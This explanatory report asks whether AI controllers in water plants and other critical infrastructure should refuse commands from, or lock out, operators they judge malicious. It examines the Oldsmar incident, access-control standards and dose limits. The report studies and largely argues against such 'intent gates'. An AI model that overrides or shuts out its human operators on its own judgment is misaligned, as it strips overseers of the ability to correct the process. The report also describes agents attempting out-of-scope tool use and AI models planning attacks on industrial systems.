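# Should AI systems running critical infrastructure withhold control from operators they distrust?

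## How plants are controlled and what the question asks

Water works, power grids and chemical plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. An operator, either in a control room or out in the field, watches the process and tells the equipment what to do. In some plants, an AI system now issues some of those commands. Such a system could also estimate whether the operator giving an order means harm, and withhold control if it concludes that they probably do.

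A brief event at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021 illustrates most of the difficulty. The plant serves about 15,000 people and doses its water with sodium hydroxide (lye) to control acidity. In the county sheriff's account, an operator noticed at about 8 a.m. on 5 February that someone had remotely accessed the computer he was monitoring. He thought little of it because his supervisor and others often did the same, the sheriff said at a press conference covered in ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Around 1:30 p.m., the sheriff said, it happened again for three to five minutes, and the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, the target value that the control system tries to hold, went from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator changed it back at once. Plant officials estimated that the change would have taken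 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking supply, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), and the city manager, Al Braithwaite, expected pH alarms to alert staff in time.

Later accounts agree that the setpoint jumped and that the operator put it back. They disagree about whether an intruder had connected remotely, who made the change and why. In *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office announced an unlawful intrusion by an unknown suspect. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners followed with a joint advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*. Its summary opens by blaming "unidentified cyber actors" but ends by noting that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. In December 2022, Idaho National Laboratory,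 working from public sources, still analysed the event as an attack.

Three months later Braithwaite, by then out of office, told a conference that it had been a "non-event". He said the FBI had concluded after four months that no attack took place. Its prevailing theory, by his account, was that the employee who caught the change had made it himself by accident while "banging on his keyboard". *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (Tampa Bay Times, 2023) and other local coverage made his remarks public. The FBI itself said only that it "was not able to confirm" a targeted cyber intrusion, which is consistent with either an accident or an intruder who left too little trace. Braithwaite was relaying the bureau's view second-hand, and he had been the official in charge, a responsibility he acknowledged in remarks quoted in FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant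 reported two years ago*. The sheriff's office still had its case open in April 2023. Staff error seems more likely than an attack, but neither has been confirmed.

An AI system at the plant would have had minutes to decide whether the change was an attack, a question investigators did not settle in months, and a wrong guess could have caused damage. If Braithwaite's account in ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* is right, the same man made the change and reversed it within two minutes. In that case, a rule that let the new setpoint through and then locked him out as a suspect would have stopped him from correcting it.

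### The control loop

The basic unit of plant control is the control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a combination of sensors, a controller and actuators. In a loop that controls acidity, for example, a probe measures the pH of the water and sends the reading to the controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target value, and calculates a correction. A dosing pump, which is the actuator, carries out the correction. The probe then measures the water again, and the cycle repeats.

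People once did all of this themselves. GlobalSpec's *Condensed Handbook of Measurement and Control, 3rd Edition* describes operators who judged a process by sight, feel, smell and sound, then turned a valve or added a shovelful of coal. Modern operators supervise the controller, mostly through a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows readings and alarms and accepts new setpoints. Leaving setpoints exposed is risky because even a loop that works perfectly will drive the process toward a harmful setpoint if given one.

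Two further layers sit outside the loop. Hazardous processes often have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Many devices also have manual controls in the field, such as a handwheel on a valve or a switch beside a pump. In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST advises plants to plan for a stepwise retreat from automation, first from normal running to an emergency mode with operators more involved, then to manual operation with no automation. That plan assumes that operators can take over when the automation malfunctions. A lockout makes this harder because it removes an operator's ability to command the plant. The harm depends on which controls the operator can still reach by hand, and how soon. Refusing one command is a much smaller intervention, since the operator can still use the screen and try something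 else.

### What AI does in control rooms in 2026

Much of the AI in critical infrastructure gives advice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a typical arrangement at a grid company. A vendor's assistant reads engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network, then helps staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and choose a diagnostic or switching action. A person decides whether to act on the advice. The survey also covers "shadow AI", unapproved tools that staff may use for troubleshooting or writing code. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

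Water utilities are also starting to use AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools. In Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, the vendor Xylem Vue describes a software layer that controls the model's access to the utility's operational systems. The design considered in this report would instead let the AI restrict the operators' access.

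Some plants use closed-loop control, in which the AI's output goes to the equipment without a person passing it on. The clearest example in drinking water is the Hwaseong plant of K-water, South Korea's state water company, which has run this way since 2022. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), the company's own presentation, describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from the intake valves to ozone dosing, in a programme that covers 43 plants. For chemical dosing, the system reads temperature, pH, turbidity and conductivity, sorts the raw water into one of ten types, predicts the dose and sets the pump. It repeats its analysis every one to five minutes. K-water estimates that an operator working from laboratory tests and reference tables takes more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. The American Water Works Association gave a broadly similar account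 after a tour, reporting that AI runs the inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use (AWWA, 2025).

It can be a short step from AI that advises operators to AI that acts without them. The Korean firm SK Ecoplant had AI that suggested settings to operators at its treatment plants and incinerators, then announced a version that would choose and carry out the settings on its own, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*.

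Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) includes notes from visitors to Hwaseong, who found minimal human involvement in dosing rates, though the plant still has 25 employees working shifts in teams of four. The AI there chooses doses and schedules. Its models use standard statistical methods, such as random forests, fitted to one to three years of plant data to predict how water behaves. K-water also has a video system that detects intruders, loitering and missing helmets, but in Shin's account it raises alerts about security and accidents and has no part in deciding who may command the plant.

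In July 2026 a team reported using a reinforcement learning model, one trained by trial and reward, to adjust the power of a small research reactor in Indiana from computers in Idaho. The model moved an auxiliary control rod, which nobody on site handled. The reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say", according to a division director quoted in Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, official guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists process models that drift over time and bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in OT.

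### Who checks whom

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort the possible arrangements between people and AI in critical infrastructure into four oversight modes.

| Mode | What the human does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Takes no routine part; the system acts within preset safety limits | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Steady running, predictive maintenance |
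| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before the system carries it out | Restoring service, other decisions with grave consequences |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the points at which the system must escalate | Crises and disaster recovery |

They treat the distinction between the second and third rows as crucial. A person on the loop may step in, while a person in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A single plant can use different modes for different functions. Hwaseong's dosing seems to fall between the first and second rows.

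In every row the person checks the machine. An intent gate is a rule by which the machine checks the person instead. The system uses its evidence about a person and a command to estimate the probability *p* that the person means harm, and it withholds control when *p* exceeds a threshold *t*. Two operators could therefore send the same command in the same minute and get different answers. A fixed cap on a chemical dose is not an intent gate, because it treats everyone alike. The designer of a gate must decide what evidence to use, where to set *t*, and whether withholding control means refusing one command or locking the person out.

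The gate causes the most trouble for the arrangement in the table's second row. Letting an AI controller (an AI system that issues or approves commands to the plant) run by itself is tolerable because somebody can override it. If the controller may refuse the override because it distrusts the person, that person can only request a change. The fourth row has a related problem. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve human command for unexpected events, when routine data and procedures are not enough. During those events, an operator's actions will also look least like the behaviour in the records from which a machine would have learned what is normal and well-meant.

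### Why the question arises now

An AI controller that relays commands from an operator's screen to a pump can refuse them, which the advisory tools of a few years ago could not do. Language models have also made it more plausible to use evidence about operators' intentions, such as messages, work orders and shift notes, whereas older software used only readings and logins.

The threat has grown as well. The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, including the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that three of the ten produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, and the best American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%.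 Frenos did not name the models. They were given information about their targets and planned attacks without carrying them out, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed. A co-founder of Frenos said that the test used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could raise the scores.

An outsider using an operator's login is a different problem from an operator with bad intentions. A plant can do a good deal about the outsider without estimating anyone's intentions, so an increase in attackers does not by itself justify an intent gate, which lets the machine decide whom to trust.

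### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The Oldsmar plant could not verify who was logging in remotely. Every computer its staff used had the same password for remote access, according to a joint situational report reproduced in the Massachusetts *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*. A correct password therefore showed only that someone knew it. Better logins would have helped the plant identify users without having to judge their motives.

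Whether a command is dangerous does not depend on who enters it. The new sodium hydroxide setpoint at Oldsmar was 111 times the old one, and it was equally dangerous whether a foreign hacker or a tired employee had entered it. Idaho National Laboratory explains that the plant treats brackish groundwater, which needs varying amounts of sodium hydroxide, so the software allowed a wide range of doses and accepted the new setpoint.

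Answering *Is this behaviour unusual?* requires a comparison with past behaviour. The morning session that the sheriff reported at Oldsmar would have passed even if it was hostile, because supervisors often connected from home. The afternoon's change was extraordinary, so it would have stood out whether it was an attack or a slip. CISA's advisory recommends suspending the access of users who show unusual activity. Suspending an office account usually means some lost work, but in a control room the unusual activity may be the right response to unusual conditions. K-water's system, for example, has separate models for heavy rain, high turbidity and excessive algae because the water doesn't behave normally in those conditions.

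An intent gate has to judge whether a person means harm, which the plant's instruments do not measure. NIST's guide lists disgruntled employees and malicious insiders among the threats to OT, alongside human error and failure to follow procedures. Any of these can produce the same entry on the control screen. An insider who misuses legitimate access may, with some patience, never do anything that looks odd. An honest operator can send a dangerous command by mistake, or a strange one for a good reason. So when software detects odd behaviour and withholds control because it "distrusts" the operator, it has inferred hostility from oddness. The Oldsmar investigators did not establish hostile intent, even with four months and a grand jury subpoena.

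## Access by identity and role

Control systems already refuse some commands after checking who is giving them and whether that person's job allows it. These checks don't involve estimating anyone's intentions. The main international standard for them is ISA/IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 3-3 sets requirements for whole control systems, and Part 4-2 sets requirements for their components, such as controllers, workstations and software.

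### From login to audit record

Suppose an operator at a water plant wants to raise the sodium hydroxide setpoint from 100 to 110 parts per million. Under a role-based policy of the kind described in ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), the command goes through five steps:

1. The operator logs in under a username and proves the claim with a password, a token, a fingerprint or a physical key. This is authentication.
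2. The system looks up the roles that the plant has given this operator.
3. It checks whether any of those roles includes permission to change that setpoint.
4. If one does, the system carries out the command. If none does, it rejects the command.
5. It writes an audit record containing the time, the source (a device, a program or a user account), the category and type of event, an event number and the result.

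A system can refuse a command from an operator who has logged in correctly. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), a paper on turning threat assessments into access rules, describes authentication as a decision about identity and the permission check as a separate decision about the command.

A command goes through if the person has proved their identity and at least one of their roles includes that command. The rule does not use *p*, the probability that the person means harm, on which an intent gate depends. Anyone with a copy of the role table can work out in advance whether a command will go through, and the plant can test each combination of role and command before relying on it. An intent gate has no such table, because its estimate of *p* can change during a shift.

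Role-based rules can still take circumstances into account. ISA notes that permissions may vary with the time, place and means of access, so a plant could let operators change doses from the control room but only view them from home. At Oldsmar, that rule would have stopped a remote intruder from raising the dose, but not an employee inside the building who hit the wrong keys.

The audit record can later show that a certain account changed a certain setpoint at 1:30 p.m., but none of the required fields gives the reason for the change. If several people share the account, the record also doesn't show which of them made it.

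### Roles and least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that users should have the fewest permissions consistent with their duties. ISA applies it to software and devices as well as people, so an AI controller would need a limited role of its own. A small water plant might divide the permissions among its people like this:

| Role | Permissions | Outside the role |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | View the process, acknowledge alarms, start and stop pumps, change chemical setpoints | Changing alarm limits or controller programs |
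| Shift supervisor | Everything an operator can do, plus temporarily extending an operator's permissions | Changing controller programs |
| Engineer | Change controller programs and alarm limits during approved work | Running the plant from day to day |
| Vendor | Inspect and repair the vendor's own equipment during a booked session | All other equipment, and any access outside the session |

The engineer in this example cannot do everything the operator can, although the engineer's job may be more senior. ISA advises against ranking roles so that each one includes the permissions of all those below it. It gives the example of a system administrator, who manages accounts but does not automatically need to operate the plant.

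The vendor's booked session is a form of just-in-time access, which grants a permission only when someone needs it and removes it soon afterwards. Plants frequently use it to limit vendors' remote connections to maintenance windows, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from CISA and four other US departments and agencies. Zero trust is a security approach that checks every access request by identity, context and risk, wherever the request comes from. Checking risk makes it more like an intent gate than a plain role table is, since evidence about a session can change whether access is granted. But that evidence may concern a stolen password or an infected laptop, and a system can act on it without inferring what the user wants.

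Least privilege limits the harm that a hostile or careless user can do, without requiring the plant to work out which users those are. For example, a vendor with a grudge can reach only one piece of equipment for one afternoon. The principle protects much less against operators, because changing chemical doses is part of their job, and even the smallest workable set of permissions lets them do things that could hurt people.

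ISA/IEC 62443 also adjusts its requirements to the attacker that a plant wants to withstand. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an alliance that ISA runs, defines four security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. The corresponding requirements for human users in part 4-2 build up as follows:

| Level | Attacker | Proof of identity | Permissions |
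|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | A login, which a group may share | Based on assigned responsibilities |
| 2 | Deliberate, with simple means and low motivation | A separate identity for each person | Adds least privilege and a table of roles |
| 3 | Sophisticated, with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | Adds a further factor, such as a token | Adds supervisor override |
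| 4 | Sophisticated, with extended resources and high motivation | Same as level 3 | Adds dual approval for actions with serious consequences |

The motivation in this table is that of an attacker whom designers imagine in advance. The plant's owner picks a level for each part of the plant, and the same requirements then apply to everyone who works there. ISA defines trust as confidence that an operation, data source, network or program will behave as expected, without mentioning anyone's motives.

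### Rules against shutting operators out

The standards limit how far access control may go. Their central concept is the essential function, a capability that a plant needs to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep its equipment available. Essential functions include safety instrumented functions, control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. A plant whose operator is locked out has therefore lost an essential function, even if it is running smoothly.

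IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the international edition of part 3-3, states that securing a plant should not put its essential services at risk, including emergency procedures. It warns that office security measures, as companies often install them, can endanger these services. ISASecure's *Evaluation planning for the asset owner*, guidance for plants seeking an inspection or certificate under the standard, restates two of the constraints in part 3-3. Access control must not prevent essential functions from operating. More generally, security measures must not harm the essential functions of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports those measures.

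An intent gate that locks out the operator on duty looks hard to reconcile with the constraint on access control. Refusing a single command would be easier to defend. The function may survive a lockout in a large control room, where a colleague can take over, but not in a small waterworks with one person on the night shift. A designer could also try to justify the gate through the risk assessment, which would have to count both the attacks the gate stops and the emergencies in which it shuts out an honest operator. The plant's owner would have to accept the result before installing the gate.

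Part 4-2 requires components to be able to limit consecutive failed logins, then deny access for a set time or until an administrator unlocks the account. The accompanying guidance makes an exception for operator workstations, where plants should not use automatic denial when an emergency needs an immediate response. Otherwise, an operator who mistypes a password three times during a chlorine alarm could have to wait fifteen minutes to try again. Elsewhere, ISA adds that identity checks "should not hamper fast, local emergency actions".

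These passages are about failed logins rather than AI, but the same reasoning applies. If several wrong passwords do not justify automatically locking a workstation in an emergency, an AI's estimate of an operator's motives is a weaker basis for doing so, because the wrong passwords are at least a definite fact.

Locking accounts is sometimes appropriate. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Use Policies* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, recommends login limits against intruders who use valid accounts, but tells plants to consider the effect on safety and availability. NIST's 2023 guide to OT security suggests that where operators stay logged in around the clock, a plant can record failed attempts and alert its security staff instead of locking the account, while keeping strict limits for administrator accounts and engineering workstations that continuous operation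 does not need. The guide also describes "log-over", in which the incoming operator takes over a running session without closing it.

The standard provides two ways around permissions that are too narrow for the situation. One is the supervisor override, which part 4-2 requires components to support at levels 3 and 4. A supervisor can extend an operator's permissions for a set time or sequence of events, so the operator can respond to unusual conditions without logging out and back in under a more powerful account. The override is manual, controlled and audited, and is meant for bypassing "automated mechanisms" in emergencies. An intent gate is an automated mechanism, so a plant built to these levels would presumably need an override for it too.

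Plants can't assume that their control software supports supervisor override. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a control software package, lists both supervisor override and dual approval as "Fail". If a plant added an intent gate to software like this, the system would have a new way to refuse operators, but the plant would lack the standard means of overruling a refusal.

Break-glass access, which ISA calls "firecall", is the other way to bypass normal permissions. In an emergency, someone without the usual privileges uses a one-time identity or password to get into a key system and fix the problem, and usually faces a review afterwards. The April guide states that "Emergency Access is Non-negotiable." CISA recommends documented procedures that the plant has prepared in advance and, where suitable, short-lived break-glass accounts with strict auditing. The guide also calls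 for staff who understand both security and plant operations, because new security measures are especially likely to disrupt work when they affect emergency overrides.

Break-glass access lets people act first and have their reasons reviewed later. An intent gate would check their reasons first, and break-glass requests are likely to seem suspicious because they come from someone without the normal permissions who wants powerful access, often at an odd hour, while the process is malfunctioning. If the gate applies to break-glass access, it may block the people who have come to help. Exempting break-glass access would let an insider who knows the procedure bypass the gate. Existing practice is to accept the risk of insider misuse and try to limit it with one-time codes and a guaranteed review.

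ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to part 4-2, would modify the clause on essential functions and delete the separate clause on least privilege.

### Stolen logins and former staff

Role-based access gives permissions to accounts, but an account can stay active after its owner's job ends, or someone else can get hold of it. In either case the system still grants the same permissions. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015, for example, used stolen logins.

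CISA describes how attackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, break into an office network and copy the credentials stored in its central directory. If the plant uses the same directory or passwords, those credentials may also give access to the control network. The attackers can then use the plant's own software, which makes their activity resemble normal operation. CISA's guide recommends separate directories for office and plant, and a second proof of identity for all privileged access from outside. In existing plants, that second proof is commonly the person's physical presence in the building.

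Physical checks can also compensate for weak logins. ISA gives the example of using guards and gates to restrict a control room to a known group of people when the equipment cannot identify each person. This helps in emergencies because the operator has already passed the check when the alarm sounds.

Shared accounts are a harder problem. CISA notes that in some plants operators may share privileged accounts, with closely monitored break-glass accounts for emergencies. Sharing is convenient because nobody needs to log out at a shift change. But everyone who has ever worked at the plant may know the password, and removing one person's access means changing it for all the others. The guide recommends password vaults, which store credentials and make them easier to change, and specific provisions for departing employees.

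A case in Kansas shows what can happen without such provisions. In January 2019 an employee resigned from the Post Rock Rural Water District, where his duties included monitoring the plant remotely after hours. On 27 March he logged in again and shut down processes that affected cleaning and disinfection, according to federal prosecutors. He later pleaded guilty. A 2021 joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and other agencies reported that his credentials were still valid after he resigned. Removing them on his last day would very probably have prevented the intrusion, without anyone having to predict what he would do two months later.

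The man who attacked the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, in the Australian state of Queensland, had worked for the contractor that installed radio-linked controllers at the council's pumping stations. He left, and the council turned him down for a job. In early 2000 he repeatedly sent radio commands that interfered with pumps and alarms, and hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. When police stopped his car that April, they found a laptop, a two-way radio and a pumping station controller, which he had set to identify itself as one of the stations.

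A guide to the standard from the German technical publisher VDE Verlag recommends deleting the temporary accounts that contractors use while designing and installing a system. This is sound advice, but it would not have stopped the Maroochy attacker, because he did not depend on a council account. He had the equipment and knew how the system worked, and the stations acted on radio messages without adequate proof of their source. Stopping him would have required recovering the equipment and authenticating the messages. Part 4-2 now requires devices to authenticate to one another from level 2 up, but CISA reported in 2026 that most OT networks still operate without authentication or encryption.

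An intent gate would have helped little in either case. At Post Rock, a list of current employees was better evidence than any analysis of behaviour. At Maroochy, the commands appeared to come from a machine, so there was no operator's intention to estimate. If the gate had attributed the pumps' strange behaviour to the staff at the controls, it would have locked out the people trying to fix the problem.

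### Insiders in good standing

An insider who still has a job, a valid login and the right role passes every check described so far. The checks are working correctly, because the plant did authorise the access and objects only to how the insider uses it. The remaining protections are the role's limits on what the insider can reach and the audit record, which may deter an attack or help to solve one.

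Organisations sometimes remove access because of what they believe a person intends. CSF Tools' *Account Management* reproduces NIST guidance, written for information systems in general, on disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. These are people for whom "reliable evidence" indicates that they intend to use their access to cause harm, or that adversaries will do so through them. Under the guidance, the managers responsible for the work, system administrators, human resources staff and lawyers should coordinate closely when disabling these accounts.

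Taking a distrusted operator off duty is the closest existing practice to restricting control based on intent, and people make that decision. They can interview colleagues, ask for an explanation and find out whether a threat was a joke. They can also time the removal for a shift change, when a replacement is ready at the controls, whereas an automatic lockout in the middle of a task may leave nobody in charge of the process.

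A meeting with the lawyers is too slow to stop an operator who is about to overdose the water supply in the next ten minutes, and it doesn't help against one who has given nobody cause for concern. An intent gate could add something to role-based access in these cases, but it would have to detect an intention that colleagues had missed, early enough to prevent harm, in someone whose account and permissions were in order.

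### AI agents with a person's permissions

Access control can also govern the AI. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that ties every action by an AI agent to the authority of a human who delegated the task. The team works at Microsoft, and the system manages network equipment across hundreds of data centres for a major cloud provider.

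Each request from an agent carries a compound identity made up of the login token of the person it works for, the agent's own identity and the context, such as the incident it is working on. The agent may take an action only if the person's permissions, the agent's role and the context all allow it. Its access can therefore never exceed that person's, and is usually much narrower.

The system checks a request at five levels and blocks it if any check fails. The agent must belong to an approved group and have permission to use both the tool and the specific function, such as reading a device's settings. The values it enters must also be allowed, so a rule can exclude anything with "prod" in its name, meaning equipment in live use. Finally, the circumstances must fit, as in one example where the agent may act only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices.

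Agents cannot change the core platform or the network devices directly. When an agent concludes something needs fixing, it passes the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Some high-risk changes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that process. Only humans can use emergency break-glass access to devices.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes. The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected by users or software to exceed their permissions, and it wrongly denied 0.3% of legitimate operations. The average check took 3.2 milliseconds. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they had hallucinated capabilities. The system refused those requests without having to establish whether the agent was confused, manipulated by an attacker or deliberately misbehaving.

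These results are encouraging, but a measure of "unauthorised" changes would miss harmful changes that the rules permitted and attempts that the system failed to detect. The false denials also matter more than they appear to. The agents carried out about 450 operations a day, so if the 0.3% rate applies to them, the system wrongly blocked one or two a day. In a cloud network, a person can often step in and finish the job. In a treatment plant, the harm would depend on whether the system blocked a routine report or a command to close a valve.

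In a plant, this design would make an intent gate difficult to build without a deliberate exception. An agent working on behalf of an operator could not lock out the shift supervisor, because the operator has no permission to do that. Somebody would have to give the agent more power over other people than the operator has, which the compound identity prevents.

The design would need changes before it could run a treatment process. It requires the delegating person to have an active session, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this causes trouble when incidents happen after hours. A chemical dosing loop needs corrections all night. If the AI controller's authority expired whenever an operator's session did, the plant would need a safe fallback, such as holding the last dose or handing the loop to a conventional controller.

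## Limits on commands, whoever gives them

On 2 February 2017, an operator at a water plant in Orange County, North Carolina, accidentally set the fluoride pump to 80%. Its normal range was about 8% to 12%, according to an engineering firm's review reported by INDY Week. Role-based access would have allowed the command because the operator was doing a routine job, and an intent gate that judged the operator perfectly would have allowed it because the operator meant no harm. A rule refusing any setting above 20% would have blocked it.

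Staff found the overfeed at 3 p.m., more than three hours after the command, according to a timeline from the utility, OWASA (2017). In a press release reproduced by the Durham County Department of Public Health, the utility said the excess fluoride had stayed inside the plant. It still had to bring in water from the city of Durham. A water main broke the next day, and customers went without usable water for more than 24 hours.

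Limits on commands are the main alternative to an intent gate. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity professor at Georgetown University, explained the reasoning for them in Scientific American's *How Hackers Tried to Add Dangerous Lye into a City's Water Supply*. Buchanan defined security as keeping attackers out of the network or restricting what they can do there, and safety as ensuring that equipment does not endanger people even when somebody instructs it to. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report on combining the two, lists foreseeable misuse under safety and malevolent acts under security, but a single cap on a chemical dose protects against both.

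### Clamps, rate limits, interlocks and safety systems

This table lists several ways engineers can limit a process, using invented figures for a plant that normally doses lye at 100 parts per million.

| Limit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint clamp | A setpoint must fall within a fixed range | Refuse any dose above 200 parts per million |
| Rate limit | A setpoint may change only so fast | Allow a rise of at most 10% an hour |
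| Interlock | A machine may run only when other equipment is in the right state | Stop the lye pump when no water is flowing |
| Safety instrumented system | A dangerous measurement moves the process to a safe state | Stop the pumps when the treated water passes a pH limit |

Clamps and rate limits act on a command before it reaches the equipment. A safety instrumented system acts on the process, so it also protects against dangers that no command caused, such as a stuck valve. It normally has its own sensors and controller, so that a fault in the ordinary control system does not disable it.

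Massachusetts's rules for dosing hazardous chemicals, including lye, were revised in 2009 and require an interlock that stops the dosing pump whenever the water pump stops or the flow ceases. If an analyser detects water that could harm the public, both pumps must shut down and an alarm must go to a certified operator, who inspects the plant before restarting it. Suppliers must test these alarms and interlocks every quarter, for example by turning off a water pump and checking that the dosing pump loses power.

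The rules let plants with staff on site around the clock rely on those staff to respond, instead of installing an automatic shutdown. That is reasonable protection against equipment faults, but it assumes that the person on duty wants to stop the harm. An operator who wanted to poison the water could ignore the alarm. The plant could guard against this by installing the automatic shutdown anyway, without trying to work out which operators might do it.

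### Applying the limits to a water plant

If someone at the plant in the table enters the Oldsmar setpoint of 11,100 parts per million, the clamp rejects it, whether that person is an intruder or an employee who hit the wrong keys. To set the clamp, engineers need to know the highest dose the plant could legitimately require. If the limit is too low, operators won't be able to treat unusual water, and if it is too high, it will let through harmful doses. At a plant whose raw water varies a lot, a useful clamp might have to change with measurements of the incoming water.

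A software clamp may also fail if an attacker can change the software. CISA's advisory on Oldsmar therefore recommends independent physical limits, such as the size of the chemical pump, the size of the reservoir and the gearing on valves. If the lye pump is small enough, an attacker who controls it can't raise the pH to a dangerous level. The advisory notes that small utilities with little cybersecurity expertise can use these limits, because they can assess the worst case without predicting how an attacker would get in.

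A pump's size limits the dose it can deliver. For one type of dosing pump, Massachusetts sets the maximum output at 20 times the best dose. At a plant that normally uses 100 parts per million, this would cap the dose at 2,000, less than a fifth of the Oldsmar setpoint but still far too much. A tank that holds one day's supply limits the total amount added. At 111 times the normal rate, it would run dry in about 13 minutes. The water treated in that time would be extremely caustic until it mixed with the rest, so the plant would still need to catch it before it reached customers.

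Downstream pH sensors provide another chance to catch a dangerous dose. Officials told Connecticut Public (2021) that Oldsmar had alarms throughout its water system, and the sheriff said the water was also checked before its release, Security Magazine reported. The water would have taken a day or more to reach the supply. In that time, staff could have corrected the dose and held back the bad water without knowing who had changed the setpoint.

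The Washington State Department of Health's *Recommended Actions Following Fluoride Overfeed* (2018) takes the same approach to fluoride, basing the response on the measured level while staff investigate the cause. Below 2 milligrams per litre, staff should leave the fluoride system on and find out what has malfunctioned. From 2.1 to 4.0, they must also notify a supervisor and report the incident to the state.

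Several modest limits can together give strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose the clamp fails to stop one bad dose in 100, the pH alarm misses one in 100 and the final check misses one in ten. Together they would miss one in 100,000. But if the clamp and the alarm run on the same computer, an attacker who controls it may disable both, and the combined miss rate could be closer to one in ten. This is the best reason to include a physical limit that no software can change.

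### Rules written in advance and patterns learned from data

A plant can also use limits to detect trouble without blocking anything. CISA's April 2026 guide to zero trust describes two ways to do this. Specification-based detection defines the range of valid behaviour in advance, which the guide calls "akin to the design of simple safety systems". Baseline-based detection builds a statistical model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it.

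The two methods can give different results. In this invented example, engineers have specified that doses up to 200 parts per million are valid while water is flowing. The baseline tracks only the dose and comes from three calm months in which doses stayed between 90 and 110.

| Event | Specification | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of 105 in normal flow | Valid | Normal |
| Dose of 160 after a storm changes the raw water | Valid | Unusual |
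| Dose of 105 with no water flowing | Invalid | Normal |
| Dose of 11,100 | Invalid | Unusual |

The storm example is a false alarm caused by gaps in the training data. CISA's guide calls baselines highly effective in OT, where equipment tends to behave steadily, but warns that the learning period must capture all the plant's modes of operation. That is hard for emergencies because a plant may go years without one. The guide suggests that experts can instead write fixed rules for edge cases and failures, such as a command that disables a component or switches the primary controller.

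In the third row, the baseline misses the danger because it had no flow data. Even a better model with that data might have been trained on too few stoppages to learn that dosing still water is dangerous, but an engineer already knows this and can write it down.

Specifications have gaps too, because they cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. An attack that stays within the valid range will pass, though a baseline might flag it as unusual. A plant could sensibly use both, blocking commands that violate the specification and alerting people to departures from the baseline. CISA's guide advises plants to limit carefully what their detection tools can block, since blocking can disrupt operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes. It also describes collaboration with operators as essential for reducing false positives.

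An intent gate that learned from operators' past behaviour would share the baseline's weakness with storms, and would then have to decide whether the unusual dose was also malicious. A specification avoids both problems for the commands it covers. The operator can read the rule, see why the system refused a dose and challenge the limit if it is wrong.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have limited what trained pilots can command for decades. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces. The computers can also keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads it can safely handle. Airbus largely introduced digital fly-by-wire with the A320 in 1988 and used it to extend this protection to all critical operational limits, according to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight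 envelope protection* (2023).

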